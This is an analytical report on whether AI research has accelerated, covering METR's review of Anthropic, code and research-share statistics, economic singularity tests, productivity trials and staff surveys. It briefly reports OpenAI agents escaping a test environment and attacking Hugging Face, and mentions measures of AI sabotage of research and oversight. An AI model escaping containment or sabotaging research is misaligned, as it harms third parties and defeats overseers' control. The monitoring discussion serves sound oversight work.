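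Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, and gets a range of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final estimate is therefore about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. An estimate of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

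The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, researchers would be only about three times as fast. The equal weighting of labour and compute matters just as much. If labour counted for a third instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would require a 27-fold speed-up, and if it counted for two-thirds, a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, so that better models further speed up the researchers, who then build still better models sooner. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, although Anthropic redacted the details.

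METR's public evidence cannot show whether the acceleration is compounding. It gives one average pace for the period before October 2025 and another for the period after. A pace that doubled once and then stayed constant could produce the same two averages as one that was still rising. Telling these possibilities apart would require several reliable estimates within the past year, and even the estimate for the whole year ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

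Whether progress from automated AI research could compound depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises this with a number, r, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals for two of them extend below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because the data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

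Chan and colleagues mention other limits on the feedback loop. Experiments may need more compute as models grow, some tasks may be hard to automate, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. They judged in September that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Cotra's extrapolation is therefore best read as describing what would happen if none of these limits became important within a year.

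### Code and research shares

Companies can count the work AI does long before its effects appear in the next model. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. According to Anthropic, the average contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In an October securities filing, the company put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

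These numbers rise much faster than progress does, because coding is only part of research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing ideas, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI wrote 80 per cent of the code instantly and nothing else changed, a project would take 60 per cent of its former time, so research would run about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, research would only double in speed, because the other work would still take half the original time.

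Thomas Kwa of METR used a similar argument to estimate what the eightfold rise implies. In the simplest version, research output depends equally on code and on other work:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily researchers can replace one kind of work with the other. If they can't, an eightfold rise in useful code is impossible, because even if code took no time to write, they could only do twice as much of everything. An eightfold rise therefore means either that some replacement is possible or that much of the new code isn't useful. For moderate degrees of replacement, output still rises by a factor of about 2.8.

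The estimate is less stable for a 45-fold rise. The simplest version sets the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 1 and gives √45, or about 6.7. Varying the elasticity from 0.7 to 1.3 gives estimates from 4.9 to 8.4.

Not all of the additional code is useful. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a small METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, because getting it now takes so little effort. Kwa treats both as reasons the true speed-up could be below 2, and other researchers at METR give them more weight than he does.

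Running Cotra's steps in reverse shows how much a rise in code would increase overall capability. The middle row starts with the 45-fold rise, divides it by 1.8 on the assumption that AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, and then halves the result on the assumption that half of the remaining code is useless.

| Rise in useful code per person | Speed of researchers | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
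|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| 12-fold | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| 45-fold | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

The last row is close to METR's 1.9, but it assumes that every extra line of code is as useful as the old ones and that ideas have not become harder to find. It also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code, and including it would raise the estimate. Code output is therefore consistent with a doubled pace but is not good evidence for it.

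The share of research that AI leads is a more relevant measure. Anthropic estimates that the proportion of its research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how well those models judge such work. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For research to run twice as fast from this alone, AI would have to lead 50 per cent of it, though AI also speeds up work that people lead.

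Unlike capability in general, this share has a known ceiling of 100 per cent, which should make its course easier to predict. But the forecast depends on the curve drawn through the two figures. A logistic curve passes 50 per cent around the end of September 2026, and a straight line in January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. People may also count the tasks differently as AI takes over old ones and creates new ones.

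Even a precise date for the midpoint of this curve would not be an inflection point in progress. If AI's share of the work, p, follows a logistic curve and its part takes no time, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^(k(t − t₀))

which rises ever faster and has no inflection point. At a share of 50 per cent research runs twice as fast, and at 90 per cent it runs ten times as fast. The share would be levelling off just as its effect on speed became largest.

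OpenAI has published an indicator of how much its research organisation uses AI agents. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026 the organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' working time for each human working day. They point out that this measures activity, not effective research labour, since an agent can run all day without finding anything useful. OpenAI noted that growing compute contributed to the rise in activity, and that people still had to steer the work.

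### What companies could report

No single indicator is reliable enough to show that AI has changed the pace of progress, so several researchers have proposed sets of indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 measures. About half mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether people would catch them. The table lists the measures that bear most directly on the pace of progress or on how much research AI does.

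| Measure | What would point to automation or faster progress | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster than before | Old tests saturate |
| Performance of AI alone against people working with AI | AI alone does better | Skilled participants are expensive, and their ability varies between studies |
| Researchers' use of time | Less time on tasks that AI can do | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
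| Uses of compute | A larger share goes to running AI inside the company | Companies have to classify each use |
| Spending on compute as a share of all research spending | It rises | It also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Companies may keep hiring even as AI does more |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list grows | Permission does not show how often AI acts |

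Only the compute needed to reach a fixed score measures progress directly. If that compute used to halve every year and now halves every six months, this kind of progress has doubled in speed, whatever scale the test uses. The evidence Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress.

The other measures are useful in combination. A company might spend a larger share of its budget on compute because borrowing became cheaper or because it started a larger training run. If researchers also spent less time on experiments, AI used more of the compute, and headcount stopped growing while models kept improving, automation would be a much better explanation. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies begin with headcount, compute use and capital share, which mostly require data they already have. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, governments could collect them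 in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

The September paper by Chan and colleagues suggests that governments consider requiring such reports, which would cover the extent of automation and the pace of progress to help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. It also suggests placing independent auditors inside AI companies, as US regulators do with nuclear plants and banks. METR's stay at Anthropic was a voluntary and temporary version of this, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

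Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure one. Even an auditor with complete access would need to know what speed, on which measure and over what period, counts as the onset. Anthropic's threshold is a partial definition, and the dispute over 1.97 and 2 shows how much detail has to be settled before anyone looks at the data.

The most useful inside information for recognising an inflection point would be about what is likely to slow progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that accelerating growth would eventually meet frictions and turn into an S-curve, but they do not know when this would happen to automated AI research. They recommend tracking the possible frictions as well as the extent of automation. A company might see experiments using up its compute, or new ideas yielding smaller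 gains, while its capability index was still rising faster each year. Gordon Moore predicted the slowdown in chips from evidence of this kind. METR saw some of Anthropic's non-public evidence on bottlenecks.

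## What economic statistics would show, and when

Governments publish figures for output, productivity and income in money, which is a scale with equal units. If the Singularity is defined as a threshold rate of economic growth, anyone can use these figures to check whether growth has passed it, without access to an AI company. The two best-known economic criteria are both growth thresholds, and neither locates an inflection point.

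### How computing could speed up growth without limit

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus describes a boundary beyond which progress in computing makes economic growth rise steeply. In the working version of the paper, he put the boundary at growth of 20 per cent a year, which doubles output every 3.8 years.

The mechanism depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, people become the bottleneck, and cheaper computing eventually stops mattering. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, businesses keep shifting from people to machines, and capital's share of national income approaches 100 per cent. Output, Y, is then proportional to capital:

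Y = cAK

Here K is the amount of capital, A is its productivity and c is a constant. If people invest a share s of output, capital grows at the rate sY/K, or scA. If A grows at a rate h, then, ignoring wear and tear,

growth rate of output = h + scA

Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate of output eventually does too. Output is still finite at every date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

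Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years and passed 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 per cent.

The timing depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In this kind of model, raising capital's share from 40 to 80 per cent takes a 7,776-fold increase in effective capital per worker (AK divided by the workforce) if the elasticity is 1.25, but only a 36-fold increase if it is 2. If it is 1, the share never rises. Nordhaus found that the actual elasticity was close to 1, and could not reliably distinguish it from 1 with the data.

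He proposed six tests and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests monthly, and the last column gives its status for each test.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
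| Rising productivity growth | No: growth had slowed since 1970 | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Rising share of information technology in the capital stock | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the series |
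| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | No | Dropped, for lack of regular estimates |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was "not near". He estimated that capital's share of income, rising at its recent pace, would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

These dates are weaker evidence than the tests themselves, because a straight-line forecast assumes a constant pace and the hypothesis is that the pace will change. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that Nordhaus used relatively little data from a short period. The tests are more useful when people keep checking them as early warnings, as Nordhaus intended.

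### The main series in 2026

The Stanford tracker follows twelve US series. In July 2026 its researchers rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of an economic transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral series included growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain). The researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

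Even the two strong ratings do not indicate a bend. For each series, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020, hold it flat from 2010, and simulate how far the series would normally stray from that level. A reading above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80 per cent counts as mild. Because the trend is held flat, a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually be rated strong. Both strong series, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing upward trends that began long before current AI.

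The capital share also depends on how statisticians treat taxes. Haver Analytics excludes taxes on production and imports when it calculates labour's share of business income, because that money goes to neither workers nor owners. Customs duties have surged recently, so a measure that includes them can show labour's share falling even when no machine has replaced a worker. By the first quarter of 2026, Haver's measure had not shown the fall in labour's share that many people expect from AI.

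Productivity is more disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that US productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4 per cent. He argues that companies have finished much of the costly preparation for AI and are starting to see the returns, but he says it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend.

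The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives other explanations. Jason Furman of Harvard attributed about 90 per cent of US growth between January and June 2025 to investment in data centres and their equipment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that, without the effect of this investment, underlying productivity gains were close to zero. Stricter immigration policy can also raise average productivity by removing workers from less productive sectors. Companies build data centres because they expect AI to be valuable, so the construction isn't evidence that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

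A narrower effect may be visible in employment. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. Young workers made up only 7.4 per cent of the sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total. The cause is uncertain, as another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

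### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the other criterion to distinguish a slow "takeoff" from a fast one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. By his definition, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

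The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would satisfy the criterion, because output would usually also have doubled over the four years ending with it. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, almost the same as Nordhaus's threshold. At 3 per cent a year, close to the recent rate, world output takes about 23 years to double.

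Suppose growth jumps from 3 per cent to a higher rate and stays there. The first four-year period in which output doubles would end 3.8 years after the jump if the new rate were 20 per cent, 3.0 years after at 25 per cent, and 1.5 years after at 50 per cent. Statisticians would then need time to compile the figures. Observers would notice the change well before the doubling was complete, since even a single year of 20 per cent growth would be far outside recent experience. But they could confirm that a takeoff was fast only after the economy had doubled within a year, which is too late for a warning.

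*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how short the warning could be even if AI improves steadily. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year while human output stays the same.

| Year | AI output at start of year, as share of human output | Growth in total output during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
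| 2 | 3.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold in year 3, and output doubles during year 5 alone. Output rises 1.98-fold over the first four years, so this path narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff and counts as fast. If human output grew by as little as 0.5 per cent a year, the path would count as slow. Ordinary errors in the statistics could therefore change the classification.

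AI output grows at the same percentage rate throughout the table. Growth in total output speeds up only because AI becomes a larger share of that output. A rise in the growth rate of national output would therefore not show that AI progress had sped up.

### How late economists recognised ordinary turning points

Recessions are a useful comparison because economists watch for them constantly and have monthly data. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when US recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists how long each announcement has taken since the committee was formed in 1978.

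| Turning point | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, when a recession begins | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Trough, when a recovery begins | 8 months | 15 months | 21 months |

The recessions that began in 1990 and 2020 had ended before the committee announced that they had started. The committee waits until it has no doubt about the turning point and the usual data revisions have come in, and it has never had to change a date it announced. The same trade-off between delay and false alarms applies to any detection rule. Troughs probably take longer to announce because the committee has to see that a recovery is lasting, and anyone trying to identify a lasting economic acceleration would have the same problem. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI's time horizon would double just over four times in fifteen months.

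Estimating the output gap, the difference between actual output and its estimated trend or potential, is harder than dating a recession. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. An economist who estimated that output was 2 per cent above trend might later learn that it had been on trend.

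The estimates were unreliable mainly because nobody can yet tell, at the end of the record, whether a deviation is temporary or the start of a new trend. Data revisions mattered less, and adding information about inflation didn't make the estimates more reliable. Faster data collection alone would therefore not solve the problem, which also affects S-curves fitted to data from before the bend.

The rise in US productivity growth in the mid-1990s is the closest precedent for the change people now look for. In 1995, Filardo's *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* reported signs of a steeper path and noted that some analysts doubted them. Later in the decade, *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that earlier shifts had taken five to ten years, and that the jump enthusiasts claimed, from 1 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent, would be larger than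 any on record.

Kahn and Rich (2003) developed a method that they calculated would have detected the acceleration in productivity within two years. They explain in *Tracking the new economy* that productivity data alone gave too little evidence, so they added consumption and workers' pay, which should follow the same long-run trend, and looked for a shift common to all the series. Even so, they described a continuing debate over whether the faster growth would last. They also calculated the two-year figure in hindsight, when they already knew that productivity had accelerated.

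*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Growth* found that a simple rule describes how economists revised their estimates of trend growth in the 1970s and 1990s. Each time new data arrived, they moved their estimate part of the way towards the latest figure. If they moved it by a tenth of the difference each quarter, they would recognise half of a lasting shift after about 20 months and nine-tenths of it after five and a half years. Such caution is sensible when most surprises in the data are temporary, but it makes economists slow to accept a lasting change.

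### Adoption, profits and revenue

Business data arrive sooner than national productivity trends. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. The two surveys cover different groups of companies, so their figures can't be subtracted to find how many adopters see no benefit.

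Adoption has a known ceiling of 100 per cent, but an inflection point in adoption would not be an inflection point in capability. The survey also counts a company that uses AI for an occasional email the same as one that has automated most of its work.

AI companies' revenue shows how much customers will pay. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* called revenue the hardest benchmark to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

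This looks like an acceleration, but Todd points out that the mix of companies could explain it. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with ten times the revenue of one growing 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd therefore proposed watching whether Anthropic could keep its pace once it earned most of the total.

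Prices and investment can respond sooner still, because they depend on what people expect. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months. This could happen if each chip could suddenly do more valuable work, but also if there were a temporary shortage. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026. They argue that this spending reveals how large a boom the firms expect, because the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The spending is strong evidence of what the firms believe, but they could be wrong.

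### Why flat output cannot rule out a bend in capability

A better AI model raises national output only after businesses have found uses for it, reorganised their work and trained their staff. Some of that effort initially lowers measured productivity, because it takes up working time without producing anything that statisticians count. If capability began to improve twice as fast today, output growth might look normal for years. Output growth could also speed up after models stopped improving, as businesses went on finding uses for them.

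Even with full adoption, output would not track capability. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged. The same basket then costs 55 per cent of its old price. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about 50 per cent. The further thousandfold improvement cuts the total cost by only about a tenth, because nearly all the remaining spending is on things AI hasn't made cheaper.

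Nordhaus would count this as a reason to prefer economic measures, because he argues that progress in computing should be weighted by the value of what it produces. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, yet productivity growth was slower at the end of that period than in the 1950s. On this view, a very large rise in test scores, like the fall in the cost of computation, is not a Singularity unless it changes what people can produce and consume.

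The case for measuring capability by market value is persuasive if the Singularity is supposed to be an economic event, and it gives capability the natural unit it otherwise lacks. But market value leaves out important effects. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to measured output, and an AI system that could disable power grids would matter before anyone had earned money from it. People who want a warning of such abilities can't wait for them to appear in the national accounts.

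The threshold used to define the Singularity determines what economic statistics can show about it. US output growth was still near its historical average in 2026, and no plausible revision would raise it to Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent, so his Singularity had not arrived. But the same figures are compatible with AI capability improving at its old pace, at twice that pace or faster.

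## Whether people living through the change can judge it

A lasting change of pace can take years to show up in economic statistics. People who use AI every day might notice one much sooner, since it seems hard to miss that your own work is going twice as fast. METR tested this in 2025 by asking software developers how much AI had sped them up and comparing their answers with the hours they had logged.

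### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had defined the tasks before the toss, so using AI to produce more code or split the work into smaller pieces would not count as higher productivity.

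| | Change in completion time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer) |

The developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had logged the times themselves. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But to judge the effect of AI, they had to compare each task with a version of it that never took place.

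Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. Some said that the work took less effort, which may be one reason they mistakenly thought it took less time.

The experts did worse, even though Becker and colleagues offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. This was a weak incentive, because a forecast of a 39 per cent saving would still have earned about $33.

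The trial doesn't show that AI slowed developers in general, because these developers knew their projects unusually well, the projects were large and old, and the AI models dated from early 2025. It is better evidence about perception, but METR knew of no other study that had compared beliefs and measurements in the same people.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer.

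METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task less informative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

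Measuring how AI affects the speed of work requires a comparison with people who still work without it, and they become harder to find as AI improves. The comparison therefore gets less reliable when a threshold of speed might be near.

The developers did have some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving.

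### What staff surveys can show

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but little value if the project didn't need the chart. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

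METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of recipients replied to METR's emails, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

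Respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels when they compare two dates, so the rise from 1.3 to 2 could be roughly right even if both numbers are too high. But respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so they were recalling the first and predicting the last. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would allow it to compare estimates made at different times.

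Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, and the productivity gains they report have risen steeply. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported a gain of 50 per cent, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They also said that nobody would otherwise have done 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain.

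| When | Who answered | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| February 2026 | 16 staff, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times on average, ranging from 1.3 to 8 |
| April 2026 | About 130 staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| November 2026 | Staff, informally | 12 times |

The reported gain rose eightfold in fifteen months, but the figures come from different people answering different questions. A few enthusiasts can also skew the averages. According to a forum post by wunan, an Anthropic system card reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold.

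Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that "four times" could mean several things. AI might be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Or the tasks employees now do might take four times as long without AI, which is worth less still, because they wouldn't do some of those tasks if AI didn't make them easy. Redwood Research guessed that AI was as useful as making every employee about 1.55 times as fast.

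The two figures imply different overall rates of AI progress. In Redwood Research's model, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55, and algorithms account for two-thirds of all AI progress. Making researchers four times as fast would therefore make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, while making them 1.55 times as fast would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

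Even people who agreed on the fourfold figure could disagree about how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what it observed. In Redwood Research's model, a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough. Better surveys of staff impressions would therefore address only part of the uncertainty.

Anthropic's survey of 16 staff in February 2026 also asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gave the answers little weight. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic told staff in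 the questionnaire that it would use the results to help rule the danger in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied that the model might meet the threshold. It then reported that no participant thought the model met it, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But METR based its view of the risk on other evidence, such as its own tests and the months of public use without any credible report of the model automating research.

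### Declarations that the Singularity has arrived

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The essay gives no measurement that would show this. It mentions scientists who felt two or three times more productive, but Becker and colleagues found at about the same time that such feelings can be unreliable. Altman also describes AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

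Altman's picture of progress makes the claim hard to check. He writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although the curve is smooth. An exponential looks this way from every point on it, so people would have had the same impression in 2015 and could have it again in 2035. In July 2026, Altman said "This is the moment" in an interview, thirteen months after he had placed the event horizon in the past.

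In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that interview and a similar statement by Elon Musk, made after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with both. He said a Singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

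| Speaker | Claim | Nearest of the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Takeoff has started | The knee |
| Altman, July 2026 | The Singularity is happening now | Probably a level, superintelligence, but with no test for it |
| Musk, July 2026 | The Singularity is happening now | Unclear |
| Jackson, July 2026 | It has not arrived | A level: AI that is independent of people |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI has dramatically accelerated progress, or soon will | A speed: twice the earlier pace |

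None of these speakers means the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. Altman, for example, expects progress to keep accelerating. Among the recent claims, only Modis's view that change is now at its peak concerns an inflection point. So Altman and Modis could both announce that the Singularity is here, even though Modis expects change to slow from now on.

### Claims that progress had stopped

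Others were announcing a plateau at about the same time. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His claim held up well for more than a year, since the loss of OpenAI's models hardly fell until February 2026, when it began to fall about seven times as fast. The claim would already have been wrong if applied to AI in general, because capability growth had sped up in 2024 by Epoch AI's measure.

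In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He had noticed a real but temporary slowdown. Progress on METR's time horizon was slow that summer, but the slow period ended in November, and within fifteen months of GPT-5's release the longest time horizon had grown about 17-fold.

Claims of a plateau have the worse record, partly because they are easier to test. Anyone who says that AI has stopped improving risks being wrong when the next model comes out. A claim that the world is "in the singularity" can't fail in this way unless the speaker names a criterion. Altman did give dates for some predictions in his essay. He expected systems capable of "novel insights" in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. The first prediction came true: in November 2026 the Lean community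 certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude.

These few statements are famous, so we can't tell from them how often such claims are right. There is also no simple correction for human bias, because the developers of 2025 overestimated how much AI was helping them, while many well-informed people underestimated how much AI progress would accelerate in 2026.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

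Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it common knowledge that human-level AI was near. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. One person can be sure that human-level AI is near without this being common knowledge.

The argument starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish.

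Yudkowsky saw nothing that would play this role for AI. People can dismiss each new achievement as not the real thing, and even those doing the work can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, but they flew in 1903.

The events of 2026 support much of this. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and called on the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in a system card published that month that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold. Yet METR's finding in November that the pace had roughly doubled surprised many people. This puzzled Mowshowitz, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that the situation was serious.

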